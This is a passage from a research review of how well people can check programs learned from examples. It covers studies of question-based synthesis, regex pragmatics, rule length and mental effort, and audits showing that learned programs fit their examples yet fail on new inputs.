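These error rates matter because Socrates, like Chan and Cotterell's algorithm, discards every program that contradicts an answer, so one wrong answer eliminates the intended program.

In automated tests, Socrates needed between four and six questions on average, depending on the kind of task. Together with the students' error rates, these averages give estimates of how often someone would get through a whole session without a mistake. The estimates assume that mistakes are independent and that the students' tasks needed about as many questions as the automated ones.

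| Kind of task | No mistakes, multiple choice | No mistakes, labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 75% | 48% |
| JSON | 25% | 20% |
| Photo editing | 60% | 13% |
| Photo search | 73% | 8% |

Multiple choice did better in every case, but only slightly for JSON. People answered the multiple-choice questions much more accurately, but Socrates needed an average of 5.6 questions, compared with 2.6 for the labelling system.

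Barnaby and colleagues also report that Socrates found the intended program in all 157 of their test tasks, while the labelling systems found it in about 76% to 86%, depending on the system and the tasks. In those tests, software supplied the answers and was always right. The researchers also included the intended program among the starting candidates, so no test was like "README", where every candidate is wrong. The result shows that Socrates's questions can identify the right program when every answer is correct. The labelling systems usually failed because they stopped once the remaining programs agreed on a fixed set of inputs, even though those programs still differed on others.

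A wrong choice may also be harder to discover than a wrong label. Every answer that Socrates offers matches at least one remaining program, so a wrong choice never produces an immediate contradiction. But a miscounted table may not match any candidate program, and a system could then ask the user to check her answer.

### Noticing a fault and getting it fixed

In some studies, people had little trouble noticing that a program was wrong but more trouble getting the system to produce a better one. *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman, 2023) tested this with 30 people. The programs were regular expressions such as "1\*0", which matches any number of 1s followed by a single 0.

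The screen showed the participant a target expression with an explanation in words. She typed strings that matched it, and the system displayed its guess after each one. She could tell whether the guess was wrong by comparing it with the target on the screen. Real users have no target to compare against, so the study doesn't measure how well people detect faults.

The researchers compared two ways of choosing among the expressions that fit the user's examples. One system chose at random. The other, which they call pragmatic, accounted for which examples a helpful person would have given. Suppose the user enters "0000" and "0010". Both strings fit "any string" and "any string that ends in 0". Someone who meant "any string" would probably have included one that ends in 1, so the pragmatic system chooses "any string that ends in 0".

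Half of the participants could enter only matching strings. They communicated the target in 57 of 60 attempts with the pragmatic system and in 29 of 60 with the random one. The other half could also enter strings that should not match, and they succeeded in 59 of 60 attempts with the pragmatic system and in 58 of 60 with the random one. Participants who could enter only matching strings often knew that the random system's guess was wrong but could not correct it.

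Five participants blamed themselves when the random system kept guessing wrongly, and one asked aloud, "Am I doing something wrong?" They were not at fault, because all five successfully communicated the same expression to the pragmatic system. Four other participants typed as many matching strings as they could without looking at the system's guesses, so they could not notice errors that were in plain view.

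Researchers have also tried to help users come up with good examples. According to Barnaby and colleagues, the interface in *Interactive Program Synthesis by Augmented Examples* (Zhang and colleagues, 2020) displays groups of similar inputs to help the user choose her next example. Vaithilingam and colleagues explain that in *Interpretable Program Synthesis* (2021), Zhang and colleagues added feedback from the system that helps the user guide it to a solution.

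In Kim and colleagues' football study, participants also corrected the virtual player's tactic after watching it, by speaking and by marking positions with a hand-held controller. Since they got the programs to match what they meant, they must have noticed at least some of the faults. But any fault they missed would have stayed in the program, so we can't tell from their successful corrections how many they missed.

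### Missed faults and false alarms

Of these studies, only those of Mayer and colleagues and Peleg and colleagues counted the faults that people missed. Barnaby and colleagues counted wrong answers, and Vaithilingam and colleagues counted how often people successfully conveyed a known target. Several of the studies also recorded people's preferences, which are an unreliable guide to what helps them catch faults. FlashProg's users preferred the questions and made fewer errors with them. But in Peleg and colleagues' study, the developers who had a choice mostly marked code, and the group that could only mark code accepted the largest share of wrong programs.

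In both studies that counted missed faults, people who answered questions or who read or marked code spent about as long on a task as people who worked with outputs or examples alone. Neither study found a significant difference in total time.

A reliable checker also has to accept correct programs, and the studies contain very little evidence about this. The best evidence comes from the developers who could respond only with examples. In five sessions, they already had a program that worked but kept trying to improve it, either because they wanted to remove an instruction that had no effect or because they did not realise that it had no effect. They all accepted the program after one or two more attempts.

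To measure how often people accept wrong programs and how often they reject right ones, researchers would have to show them a mixture of both and record which ones they accept. They would also have to consider what people expect. Participants in these studies knew their job was to improve the system's first attempt, so they had a reason to look for faults. Someone whose spreadsheet has filled in the last fifty columns correctly has less reason to check the next one closely.

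## Experiments on length and mental effort

The programs in these user studies were short. For example, the developers who could mark faulty code never had to read more than six instructions. Learned programs can be much longer, and a longer program has to fit more examples before the fit is good evidence that it is correct. A longer program may also be harder to follow, but "long" can mean two things.

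A program can have a long text or take many steps to run. The ILP program that finds the last letter of a word has only two rules, but a person who runs it on "algorithm" has to remove the first letter eight times to reach "m". A lookup table of a thousand names has a thousand lines, but a person needs only one line to shorten a name. In most procedures the length of the text and the number of steps grow together, so it is hard to show by experiment which one causes mistakes.

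### The cognitive window

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* conjectures that a learned program helps people only if it stays within two limits, one on how hard the rules are to learn and one on how much work they take to apply. The researchers call the range inside these limits the *cognitive window*.

For the first limit, they compare a person learning rules to an ILP system searching for them. Suppose the learner has four rule templates and knows five relations, such as "father" and "mother". Each rule has a conclusion and two conditions, so the learner picks one of the four templates and puts one of the five relations in each of three places. That gives 4 × 5 × 5 × 5, or 500, possible rules. With m templates, p relations, j conditions per rule and n rules, the number of possible programs is

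m^n × p^((1+j)n)

| Rules in the program | Possible programs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 500 |
| 2 | 250,000 |
| 3 | 125 million |

The researchers conjecture that any group of people has a maximum number of rules that all its members can understand. The number of possible programs with that many rules is the group's limit. They predict that people will do worse after studying a learned program from a larger set of possible programs than after studying the examples alone.

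This limit makes sense for someone who has to discover the rules, but a person reading three rules doesn't have to choose them from 125 million possibilities. The researchers assume that people who learn from an explanation still search this way, but they did not test this directly. The formula also doesn't take into account the names of the relations, so a program gets the same number whether a relation is called "parent" or "p1".

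The second limit concerns the effort of running the program in one's head. To measure this effort, the researchers add up the symbols a person would have to keep track of at each step. A variable, which stands for something not yet known, counts as one. A relation counts as one plus the total for everything it applies to. A name or number counts as one per character, and the final "true" or "false" counts as one.

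Their example is a move in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). X is to play in this position:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | O |
| empty | X | empty |
| O | empty | O |

The program finds a legal move. The board adds ten to its mental-effort score, one for the board itself and one for each of its nine squares.

| Step | Symbols | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a move from this position | "move", the board, the unknown new board | 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 |
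| Find one: X takes the middle of the bottom row | "move", the old board, the new board | 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 |
| Finish | "true" | 1 |
| Total | | 34 |

The move completes the middle column and wins the game. If the player had also worked out the results of the other two legal moves, the same counting method would add 42.

The researchers compare the mental effort of applying the explained strategy with that of a basic solution that uses as few concepts as possible, rather than with a fixed limit. In noughts and crosses, the basic solution uses only "make a move" and "recognise a win", and the player looks ahead until she finds a win. If the explained strategy takes at least as much effort as the basic solution, they predict that the explanation won't help.

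These values only roughly approximate human effort. A person who sees the board at a glance probably doesn't handle it as ten separate symbols. The measure also gives "Bill" a value of four and a two-letter code a value of two, although the Osnabrück students scored higher on average with ordinary names than with codes.

### The Island Game

The researchers first tried teaching noughts and crosses to undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school, and people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. They found that explanations had no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the researchers thought too much information had overwhelmed the pupils.

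They then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which two players take turns to claim nine territories on three islands. Each territory has one or more resources. A player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. The islands can stand for the rows of the grid and the resources for its columns and diagonals, so every winning line has a counterpart.

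A system called MIPlain learned a strategy as a set of logical rules, and the researchers turned the rules into text and pictures. The strategy relies on "pairs", in which a player holds two places in a winning line and the third is free.

Each participant chose moves in 15 positions, practised on nine, and then chose moves in 15 more, which were rotated or reflected versions of the first 15. After each practice move, everyone learned which move was right, but only one group also saw the explanations. Winning took one, two or three of the player's own moves, depending on the position.

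The researchers compared 58 of the 90 Mechanical Turk participants, all with starting scores close to average. Of these, 29 received explanations and 29 did not. The table shows the results. The number of possible programs is based on the researchers' count of four templates, two relations and two conditions per rule.

| Moves needed to win | Strategy | Rules | Possible programs | Effect of the explanation |
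|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Complete a line | 1 | 32 | No significant difference |
| Two | Make two pairs at once and leave the opponent with none | 2 | 1,024 | Better than learning alone (p = 0.028) |
| Three | Make one pair, so that the opponent has to block it, then make two at once | 7 | 34 billion | Worse after the explanation than before it (p = 0.005) |

The researchers explain all three results with the cognitive window. For a win in one move, the explained strategy is the same as the basic solution, so it saves no effort. For a win in two, counting pairs saves the player from looking ahead. For a win in three, the explained strategy also saves effort, but it has too many rules for people to learn, and they may have remembered only part of it.

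The researchers define harm as doing worse than people who learned alone, but the p-value of 0.005 is for a drop from the group's own earlier score. The two groups had started at about the same level on these positions.

Another 30 participants, 15 in each condition, also had to describe the strategy behind six of their moves. The researchers chose these moves from the second test, starting with wrong and hesitant ones, so the scores below are probably lower than the participants' overall scores.

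| Moves needed to win | Correct, learned alone | Correct, with explanations | Good descriptions, learned alone | Good descriptions, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 16 of 28 (57%) | 12 of 24 (50%) | 9 | 8 |
| Two | 14 of 33 (42%) | 19 of 37 (51%) | 1 | 2 |
| Three | 15 of 29 (52%) | 14 of 29 (48%) | 0 | 0 |

People again scored higher with explanations for wins in two moves but not for wins in three, though the differences are small. Very few people could describe the two-move strategy properly, even when they had chosen the right move. Nobody gave a good description of the three-move strategy.

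The researchers used these descriptions to set the first limit. The three-move strategy has four conditions about pairs. Participants from Mechanical Turk rarely described more than one of them, so the researchers set that group's limit at two rules. A small group of students at the University of Bamberg rarely described more than two, so the researchers set that group's limit at four. A strategy of seven rules exceeds both limits, but any limit from two to six rules would fit the results. To test the conjecture properly, researchers would have to set a group's limit first and then predict how that group will do with new programs.

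The student results don't show whether the explanations did any harm. Only nine students had starting scores close enough to average for the comparison, seven of whom saw explanations, and their scores varied too much to tell.

Even the larger sample can't show that length caused the harm. The three-move strategy has more rules than the two-move strategy, but it also requires the player to look further ahead, and its positions are harder with or without an explanation. Participants also had to remember the strategy during the second test.

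### Longer rule sets that stay on the screen

An experiment outside the field of learning by example avoids the memory problem and varies the kinds of length one at a time. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote rule sets by hand to resemble those that machines learn. The rules described which foods imaginary aliens preferred or which medicines suited them, so nobody could answer from experience. Under one rule, an alien that was calm, or that was nodding on a sunny day, wanted spices or a combination of vegetables and grains.

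Participants answered three kinds of questions while looking at the rules. They chose a suitable food or medicine, judged whether a recommendation agreed with the rules, or decided whether changing one fact about the alien would change the verdict on a recommendation. In one experiment, the rule sets had two, five or ten lines. In others, the researchers varied the number of new concepts or how often the same condition appeared.

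The table shows how much each change added to the time people took to reach a correct answer.

| Change | Extra seconds, food | Extra seconds, medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in the output of each line | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Defining the concepts by name instead of writing them out each time | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |

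After correction for the number of tests, the effects of new concepts and of naming them were significant for both food and medicine. The effects of lines and output terms were significant for only one of the two, and the effect of repetition was significant for neither.

Going from two lines to ten added about eight or nine seconds, and going from one new concept to five added about 24. One likely reason is that readers can skip a line that doesn't apply, but the researchers designed the questions so that people had to use every concept. Each extra concept therefore required another step of reasoning, while an extra line was often just more text to look through. This suggests that extra reasoning steps slow readers down more than extra text does.

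Lage and colleagues had expected named concepts to be quicker to use, because they make the other lines shorter. They suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. Their design also gave the names little chance to be useful, because each name appeared only twice after its definition and every question was about a different alien.

None of the changes had a significant effect on accuracy. That is encouraging for people who must read ten lines instead of two, but it may not apply to most readers. The researchers recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, excluding most of the others because they had failed practice questions. They also told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people could make up for harder rules by taking longer. Someone checking a program in a hurry might make more mistakes.

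People found it hardest to say what would happen if a fact changed. In the experiment on the number of lines, they took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer these questions than to choose a food or medicine, and they got more of them wrong. A person looking for faults in a learned program faces a similar question when she wonders what would happen if a name had three words instead of two. She also has to think of the change herself, whereas these participants were told what had changed. They also didn't have to judge the rules, because the rules defined what each alien wanted.

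### Recursion, names and steps

A recursive program can be short but take many steps to run. The Osnabrück students scored lowest on "ancestor", the only recursive relation, but they also saw it last. To follow a recursive program, a reader has to understand how a rule can refer to itself and then keep track of her place as she applies it repeatedly. The ancestor score doesn't separate these two difficulties.

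The measure of mental cost handles recursion awkwardly. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* applies it to a program that merges two sorted lists. Merging a list that contains only 1 with a list that contains only 0 has a cost of 60, but the count stops after four entries, which cover only taking the numbers out of the lists. The program hasn't yet compared 1 with 0. The cut-off keeps the cost finite for a recursive program that never finishes, but it also makes the cost of a long run depend on where the researchers decide to stop.

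The evidence on unfamiliar names is clearer, although it comes from one short program. Replacing "father" and "mother" with codes significantly lowered scores for "grandfather", even though the number of rules and steps stayed the same. Lage and colleagues compared defining a concept by name with writing it out, so their experiment did not test the effect of unfamiliar names.

An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers could show people the two rules for finding a word's last letter and have them apply the rules to "cat" and to "algorithm". The text, the names and the use of recursion would be the same, but "algorithm" takes six more steps. They could then replace only the names of the relations with codes. To test the effect of recursion, they could compare the two rules with a version that has a separate rule for each word length, which would be longer but not recursive.

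### Teaching merging before sorting

A teacher can divide a procedure that is too long to learn at once. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* used merge sort to test whether the order of the parts matters.

Merge sort puts a list in order by merging shorter lists that are already in order. A person merges 2, 5 with 1, 3 by comparing the first number in each list, taking the smaller, and repeating until one list is empty. The procedure starts by treating every number as its own list. For 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1, the first round gives three lists: 4, 6; 2, 5; and 1, 3. The second round merges the first two into 2, 4, 5, 6 and leaves 1, 3 alone, and the third merges the remaining two lists.

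An ILP system learned rules for merging and sorting. Sorting needed three rules if the system already had rules for merging, and five if it didn't. Merging also needed three rules, so dividing the procedure made the full program slightly longer, at six rules instead of five, but neither part had more than three.

The researchers conjecture that this makes sorting easier for people to learn too. They raise the number of available relations to the power of the number of rules needed. A learner who knows merging has eight relations and needs three rules, which gives 8³, or 512. A learner who doesn't has six relations and needs five rules, which gives 6⁵, or 7,776. The comparison leaves out the effort of learning to merge.

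To test the conjecture, the researchers hid the numbers behind pictures of fruit. Participants couldn't see how heavy a fruit was, but they could compare two fruits on a balance. The researchers recruited 124 people from Mechanical Turk and analysed the results of 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to average. They grouped these people by which task they learned first and by whether they saw explanations of merging.

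| | With explanations of merging | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Merging first | 20 people | 20 people |
| Sorting first | 20 people | 19 people |

The score measured how closely a person's order matched the correct one. People who had learned merging first did better on the sorting test (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on either merging or sorting.

This is good evidence that the schedule mattered, but dividing the procedure into parts may not be the reason. Everyone took the sorting test last. Those who learned merging first went straight from practising sorting to the sorting test, while those who learned sorting first practised merging in between. The researchers acknowledge that people may better remember what they learned at the beginning or end of a session. To rule this out, the second group could have practised an unrelated task instead of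 merging, just before practising sorting.

The researchers had predicted that explanations wouldn't help with merging, because the explained method takes as much effort to apply as the basic one. They count the lack of a significant difference as confirmation. But a small or moderate benefit could have gone undetected with about 40 people in each condition.

The researchers also compared the order in which people weighed the fruit with the steps of several sorting methods. Among those who learned merging first without explanations, the number who used something like merge sort at least once rose from two in practice to nine in the test. The 20 who also saw explanations moved towards quick sort instead, which picks one item and separates the rest into lighter and heavier ones. Seven of them used something like it in practice, and 13 did in the test. A person can therefore sort a list well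 without following the procedure a teacher has in mind.

Nobody in the study saw an explanation of the sorting rules, so the study doesn't test whether people can read a long program more accurately in parts. Dividing a program could help a checker in another way, because she could test merging alone before checking the sorting rules that use it. However, merging works only when both lists are in order. If the first list is 5, 2 and the second is just 3, the method compares 5 with 3, takes the 3, and then adds the first list, which gives 3, 5, 2. A program can therefore fail even when each part does its own job correctly, because one part may pass the wrong kind of list to another.

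### Explanations written by language models

The researchers used templates to write the explanations in the Island Game and merge-sort studies, and an expert has to design new templates for each subject. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, first posted in September 2025, Muggleton and colleagues tried to automate this. An ILP system learned a strategy for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit. Two language models trained on code described the learned programs in English, and another model combined the descriptions into an explanation.

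The strategy is to choose the test that divides the possible faults most evenly. If one of eight parts in a row is faulty, a test in the middle narrows the fault to four parts whatever the result. A test after the first part might find the fault at once, but it will usually leave seven parts to check.

The researchers recruited 150 people and analysed 144, after excluding six who took too long. Forty learned alone, 62 read the explanations from language models, and 42 read short explanations written by experts. Everyone practised on circuits and then tried to choose the best first test in 15 new problems. Five were about circuits, five about finding a blockage in water pipes, and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The score depended on how much information the chosen test would provide.

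| Kind of problem | Difference among the three groups |
|---|---|
| Electrical circuits | Not significant (p = 0.32) |
| Water pipes | Not significant (p = 0.85) |
| Ordered lists | Not significant (p = 0.41) |

Before the trial, three language models had rated explanations for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. They rated the automated system's explanations higher than the hand-written templates from the Island Game and merge-sort studies. They also gave fairly high scores (8, 6 and 9) to a wrong explanation, which advised counting the parts before and after a test point along one path. That method doesn't work in general when a circuit branches.

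The researchers checked the highest-rated explanations themselves and chose one for each of three lessons. They think the chosen explanations were still too long for the task. For the last lesson, the experts explained the rule in 38 words: find the sizes of the two groups each test would produce, and choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The language model used more than 300 words and introduced four named strategies, including a "Circuit Divider" and a "Group Size Calculator". If new concepts slow readers down as much as they did in Lage and colleagues' experiment, these names may have hindered readers more than they helped.

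Length wasn't the only difference, though. The explanation for the second lesson can mislead a reader who takes it literally. Suppose gates 1 and 2 both supply gate 3, which lights a bulb and needs power from both. One gate is faulty, so the bulb is off. The user adds power to the cable between gates 1 and 3, and the bulb comes on. Gate 1 must be faulty, because gates 2 and 3 are working.

Under the language model's explanation, a gate can be ruled out only if it gets all its power from the test point. Gate 3 also gets power from gate 2, so it can't be ruled out, and neither can gate 2. The experts' version puts gate 1 in a group of its own, because its only outgoing cable leads to the test point. The researchers had judged that the language model's explanation described the strategy correctly. But people who read it may have failed to improve partly because it was confusing or wrong for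 some circuits, and a shorter version with the same fault might not have helped.

The expert explanations didn't help everyone either. Among the 56 people who had done best on their first problem, those who read the expert explanations did better on circuits than those who learned alone (p = 0.046) and those who read the language model's version (p = 0.038). The language model's version was no better than learning alone (p = 0.75).

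The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and the way they extended it is a reason for caution. For ordered lists, they found a benefit from the expert explanations among strong starters who had spent longer reading. For water pipes, they found it among strong starters who had read quickly, and only on the harder problems. There are so many ways to divide 144 people that some groups will show a difference by chance. A new trial could test the idea by choosing the strong starters in advance and giving them the same explanation in a short and a long version.

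### Approving a specification

In all these experiments, people learned or applied a procedure that the researchers believed to be correct. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), a study from outside the field of learning by example, instead asked participants to decide whether a set of formal rules was good enough for its purpose. Some of the 62 participants already knew formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems.

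The rules were in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over time. For example, a rule might require a robot to reach a door within 20 seconds and to stay at least a metre from the wall until then. In the experiment, the rules controlled a player in a game of capture the flag on a grid. Participants had to decide whether the rules would keep the player safe and let it complete its task.

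Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would get a yes-or-no question right 50% of the time. Siu and colleagues found that familiarity with formal methods and level of education both significantly affected accuracy.

Participants also tended to approve the rules they saw, which made them more accurate on valid specifications and less accurate on invalid ones. An overall score can hide this kind of error, because if half the specifications were valid, a person who approved everything would get half the answers right while missing every invalid specification.

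This task is closer to checking a learned program than answering questions about a family tree is, because the participants had to compare the rules with a goal. It was also demanding in a way that the number of rules doesn't measure, because finding a fault requires imagining a game that obeys every rule and still ends badly, and a short set of rules can allow many games.

The study did not compare short specifications with long ones, so it can't show how much of the difficulty came from length. It also doesn't show that people would do equally badly with spreadsheet formulas, which use more familiar operations and don't usually describe events over time. Siu and colleagues recommend presenting specifications better, training people to validate them, and testing whether these changes help before calling such specifications interpretable.

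## Audits of programs that fit their examples and fail on new inputs

Researchers can measure how often learned programs go wrong, and so how much there is for a checker to catch, without having anyone read the programs. They run programs that fit their examples on new inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones.

Whether people can check a learned program depends partly on the examples it was learned from. A benchmark designer may write a program with two rules, use it to produce some examples, and assume that a learner needs both rules to fit them. Before testing any learner, Du checks that assumption in a small language whose only instruction is find-and-replace.

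### Proving that one rule isn't enough

A rule in this language replaces one to three letters with up to three letters. With an alphabet of 17 letters, there are about 27 million possible rules. A computer doesn't have to try them all, because a rule that changes any of the examples must replace letters that appear in an input and insert letters that appear in an output.

Here are five examples of the program that turns "dzexa" into "dzazy" by replacing "ex" with "azw" and then "wa" with "y".

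| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| yf | yf |
| gud | gud |
| czua | czua |
| dzexa | dzazy |
| bwcied | bwcied |

The inputs contain 38 different pieces of one to three letters, and the outputs contain 37. A rule can replace an input piece with an output piece or with nothing, so there are 38 × 38, or 1,444, rules to try. Only one of them, replacing "exa" with "azy", fits all five examples, so the examples don't require two rules.

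Du then adds a sixth example in one of two versions. In one version, "iiiexa" becomes "iiiazy", which the single rule also gets right. In the other, "wbawex" becomes "wbayzw". The single rule leaves "wbawex" unchanged because it doesn't contain "exa", so no one-rule program fits all six examples and the shortest solution has two rules. Du calls the proof of this a certificate. The two versions have inputs of the same length and outputs of the same length, and take the same number of edits to turn the input into the output, so a learner can't use these features to tell which version is harder.

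### From three shared examples to six

Du built 120 pairs of tasks like this and gave two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Think, one attempt at each task. Du varied the number of examples shared by the two tasks in a pair from three to six. The table shows how often the models returned a program that fitted all the examples they were shown.

| Shared examples | Qwen, one rule enough | Qwen, two rules needed | Olmo, one rule enough | Olmo, two rules needed |
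|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 of 119 | 15 of 119 | 53 of 119 | 14 of 119 |
| 4 | 61 of 119 | 15 of 119 | 47 of 119 | 19 of 119 |
| 5 | 67 of 120 | 12 of 120 | 52 of 120 | 15 of 120 |
| 6 | 68 of 120 | 19 of 120 | 54 of 120 | 13 of 120 |

The models did much worse when the examples required two rules, and the number of shared examples made no clear difference. However, in almost every task the program changes only one of the shared examples, whether there are three or six. It leaves the rest unchanged, including 119 of the 120 that Du added to go from five to six. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if a user gave more examples of the change she wants.

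An example whose output is the same as its input can still help rule out a wrong program. In one of Du's tasks, the intended program replaces "f" with "fdd" and then "db" with "c". A shortcut that replaces "b" with "dc" gives the same result on strings such as "fb", which both programs turn into "fdc". The only example that ruled out the shortcut was "iyxbdc", which the intended program leaves unchanged but the shortcut turns into "iyxdcdc". A user who demonstrates only the rows that need changing would not supply this example.

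Most of the failed runs in this study produced no program that a person could accept by mistake. In 1,207 of the 1,920 runs, the model ran out of room or gave an answer that the scoring software couldn't read as a program. Checkers should worry about the programs that fit the examples, because those can still fail on new inputs.

### Right on ordinary strings, wrong where the rules apply

Du ran every returned program on two further sets of strings, one random and one in which every string triggered both rules of the intended program. For comparison, Du also wrote a conventional search program that tries one-rule programs, then two-rule programs, and returns the first one that fits. The table gives the share of outputs that matched the intended program, with five shared examples. A run that returned no program counts as zero.

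| Learner and task | Random strings | Strings that trigger both rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, one rule enough | 48.1% | 0.6% |
| Qwen, two rules needed | 12.0% | 2.8% |
| Olmo, one rule enough | 34.3% | 0.4% |
| Olmo, two rules needed | 12.6% | 2.0% |
| Search, one rule enough | 87.2% | 0.4% |
| Search, two rules needed | 70.3% | 40.4% |

When one rule was enough, the search always found a program that fitted all six examples. Those programs were right on 87% of random strings but almost never on strings that triggered both rules. A program that returned every string unchanged would score about the same on the random strings, because the intended programs leave 87% of them unchanged.

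A person who tested such a program on random rows could easily be falsely reassured, because a program that is right on 87% of inputs passes three random tests about two times in three. Testing rows where she expects something to change would work better, but she can only do this if she already knows roughly when the intended rules apply.

The six examples contain no evidence of a second rule, so these errors don't show a fault in the learner. But adding that evidence didn't solve the problem. When the examples required two rules, the search found a fitting program in 95 of 120 tasks and ran out of time in the other 25. The programs it found had the right number of rules and fitted every example, but they were right on only about 51% of the strings that triggered both rules.

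The language models did worse, partly because they often returned no program. In the runs that did produce one, Qwen's programs were right on about 1% of these strings when one rule was enough and about 17% when two were needed. When missing programs are counted as wrong, neither model got above 5.8% on the two-rule tasks across all numbers of shared examples.

These results come from artificial tasks and small models. Du kept only 120 of 15,004 proposed programs, choosing ones whose rules interact, and the strings have no meaning that could help a learner guess the rule. Percentages this low shouldn't be assumed to apply to Flash Fill.

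### Shortcuts in an existing set of tasks

The same method can audit tasks that other people made. Du applied it to a saved collection of 1,008 tasks, each with five examples and the program of two to five rules that produced them.

| Rules in the original program | Tasks | Tasks that one rule can solve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 246 | 20 |
| 3 | 253 | 3 |
| 4 | 253 | 0 |
| 5 | 256 | 0 |

In one of the 23 tasks with a shortcut, the original program replaces "v" with "zi", then "z" with "zv", and then "z" with "b". The shortcut just replaces "v" with "bvi", and it gives the same outputs on all five examples. Both programs turn "vve" into "bvibvie", for instance. But the original turns "z" into "bv", while the shortcut leaves it unchanged. None of the five example inputs contains a "z", so a learner working from them had no reason to prefer the longer program.

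The count of 23 tasks is a minimum because Du's method rules out one-rule programs completely but doesn't list every program of two, three or four rules. For 759 of the tasks, a program shorter than the original may exist.

### What three passes say about code and about a prompt

Few users could produce a certificate. They are more likely to try a program on a few cases and trust it if it passes. In *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how well passing a few cases predicts a program's performance. They compared ordinary code with prompts, which are plain-language instructions that a language model carries out afresh on each input.

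The study used 70 tasks of four kinds: text patterns, short Python functions, operations on lists, and coloured-grid puzzles. A language model wrote ten programs and ten prompts for each task, for a total of 700 of each. The researchers ran every program and prompt on about 100 inputs and recorded the share it got right. Most programs were either right every time or wrong every time. The prompts' scores varied much more, and many prompts were right on nearly all inputs but not every one.

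To predict performance from a few tests, Zheng and colleagues treat each test as the toss of a coin that lands on "pass" with an unknown probability θ. They start with the share of programs at each value of θ. After a passes and b failures, they multiply each share by

θ^a × (1 − θ)^b

and rescale the results so that they add up to one.

The share of passing programs or prompts that are always right depends on the mix before testing, as two invented examples show. Suppose that out of 100 programs, 50 are always right, 10 are right 80% of the time and 40 are always wrong. Three tests remove the 40 that are always wrong and about half of the 10, so about 91% of the programs that pass are always right. Now suppose that out of 100 prompts, 20 are always right, 60 are right 80% of the time and 20 are always wrong. About 31 of the 60 pass all three tests, so only about 39% of the prompts that pass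 are always right.

The measured shares also led to the conclusion that, in this collection, a few passes are more informative about code than about a prompt. After three passes, the prediction was close to 100% for code but still uncertain for a prompt.

That result is weaker support for learned programs than it might seem. The three tests have to be fresh, not the examples the learner had to fit. The text patterns and Python functions, 30 of the 70 tasks, came with a description in words, so the model didn't have to guess from examples what the user meant. 100 trials can also miss a rare fault, so "always right" means only that no fault appeared in those trials.

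Many of Du's search programs were right on most random strings but wrong on a particular kind, so code can show the same pattern that Zheng and colleagues found in prompts. Whether three passes are reassuring depends on the tasks as well as on whether a computer or a language model runs the instructions.

The contrast with prompts also depends on the model. Zheng and colleagues found that prompts behaved more like code with GPT-5-mini than with the older, weaker GPT-4o-mini. Both models are well behind the leading models of 2026, so the gap between prompts and code may be narrower now.

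For prompts, the researchers suggest replacing the general starting shares with more specific ones. Their method finds similar tasks and prompts in a collection, measures how well those prompts perform, and uses the results as the starting point. On 60 prompts, this predicted performance better than starting from the whole collection or from no information. The method can't help with an intention that isn't in the collection.

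### Right grids from unintended rules

The coloured-grid puzzles in that study come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). A solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The usual score is the number of correct grids, regardless of how the solver produced them.

Progress by that score has been fast. The best entry in the 2024 competition solved about 54% of the puzzles in a hidden test set, and a preview of OpenAI's o3 then reached 88% on a different one. Reasoning models have since passed human performance on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. The system built by Zeng and colleagues scored 99.2% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Fable 5. Tests on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, also count correct grids, so even a perfect score there would not show which rules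 a model had used.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, examined the rules that three models wrote to solve puzzles from *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). The benchmark groups puzzles by simple ideas, such as "inside and outside", to test whether a solver has grasped each idea. For each of 480 test grids, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had to produce the new grid and a rule in plain English.

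In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude gave that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. The colour numbers are arbitrary labels that the researchers used to turn the pictures into text. Gemini's rule fitted all the demonstrations by coincidence but then produced the wrong grid. o3's rule, to remove the smallest objects, didn't even fit the demonstrations.

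Beger and colleagues read the rules and sorted them into three kinds: intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, and incorrect. For the first two kinds, the table shows how often the rule came with a correct grid. The counts are calculated from the percentages they report for puzzles presented as text, with the models allowed to run Python.

| Model | Correct grid with the intended rule | Correct grid with an unintended rule |
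|---|---|---|
| o3 | 264 of 275 (96%) | 76 of 137 (55%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 210 of 221 (95%) | 57 of 105 (54%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 212 of 276 (77%) | 25 of 70 (36%) |

Together, the models gave 1,084 rules that fitted every demonstration. Of these, 312 (29%) were not the intended rule. Someone who checked only the new grid would have accepted 158 (51%) of those 312, because they came with a correct grid. Claude's figures are lower partly because some of its grids were in the wrong format, and the researchers counted these as wrong.

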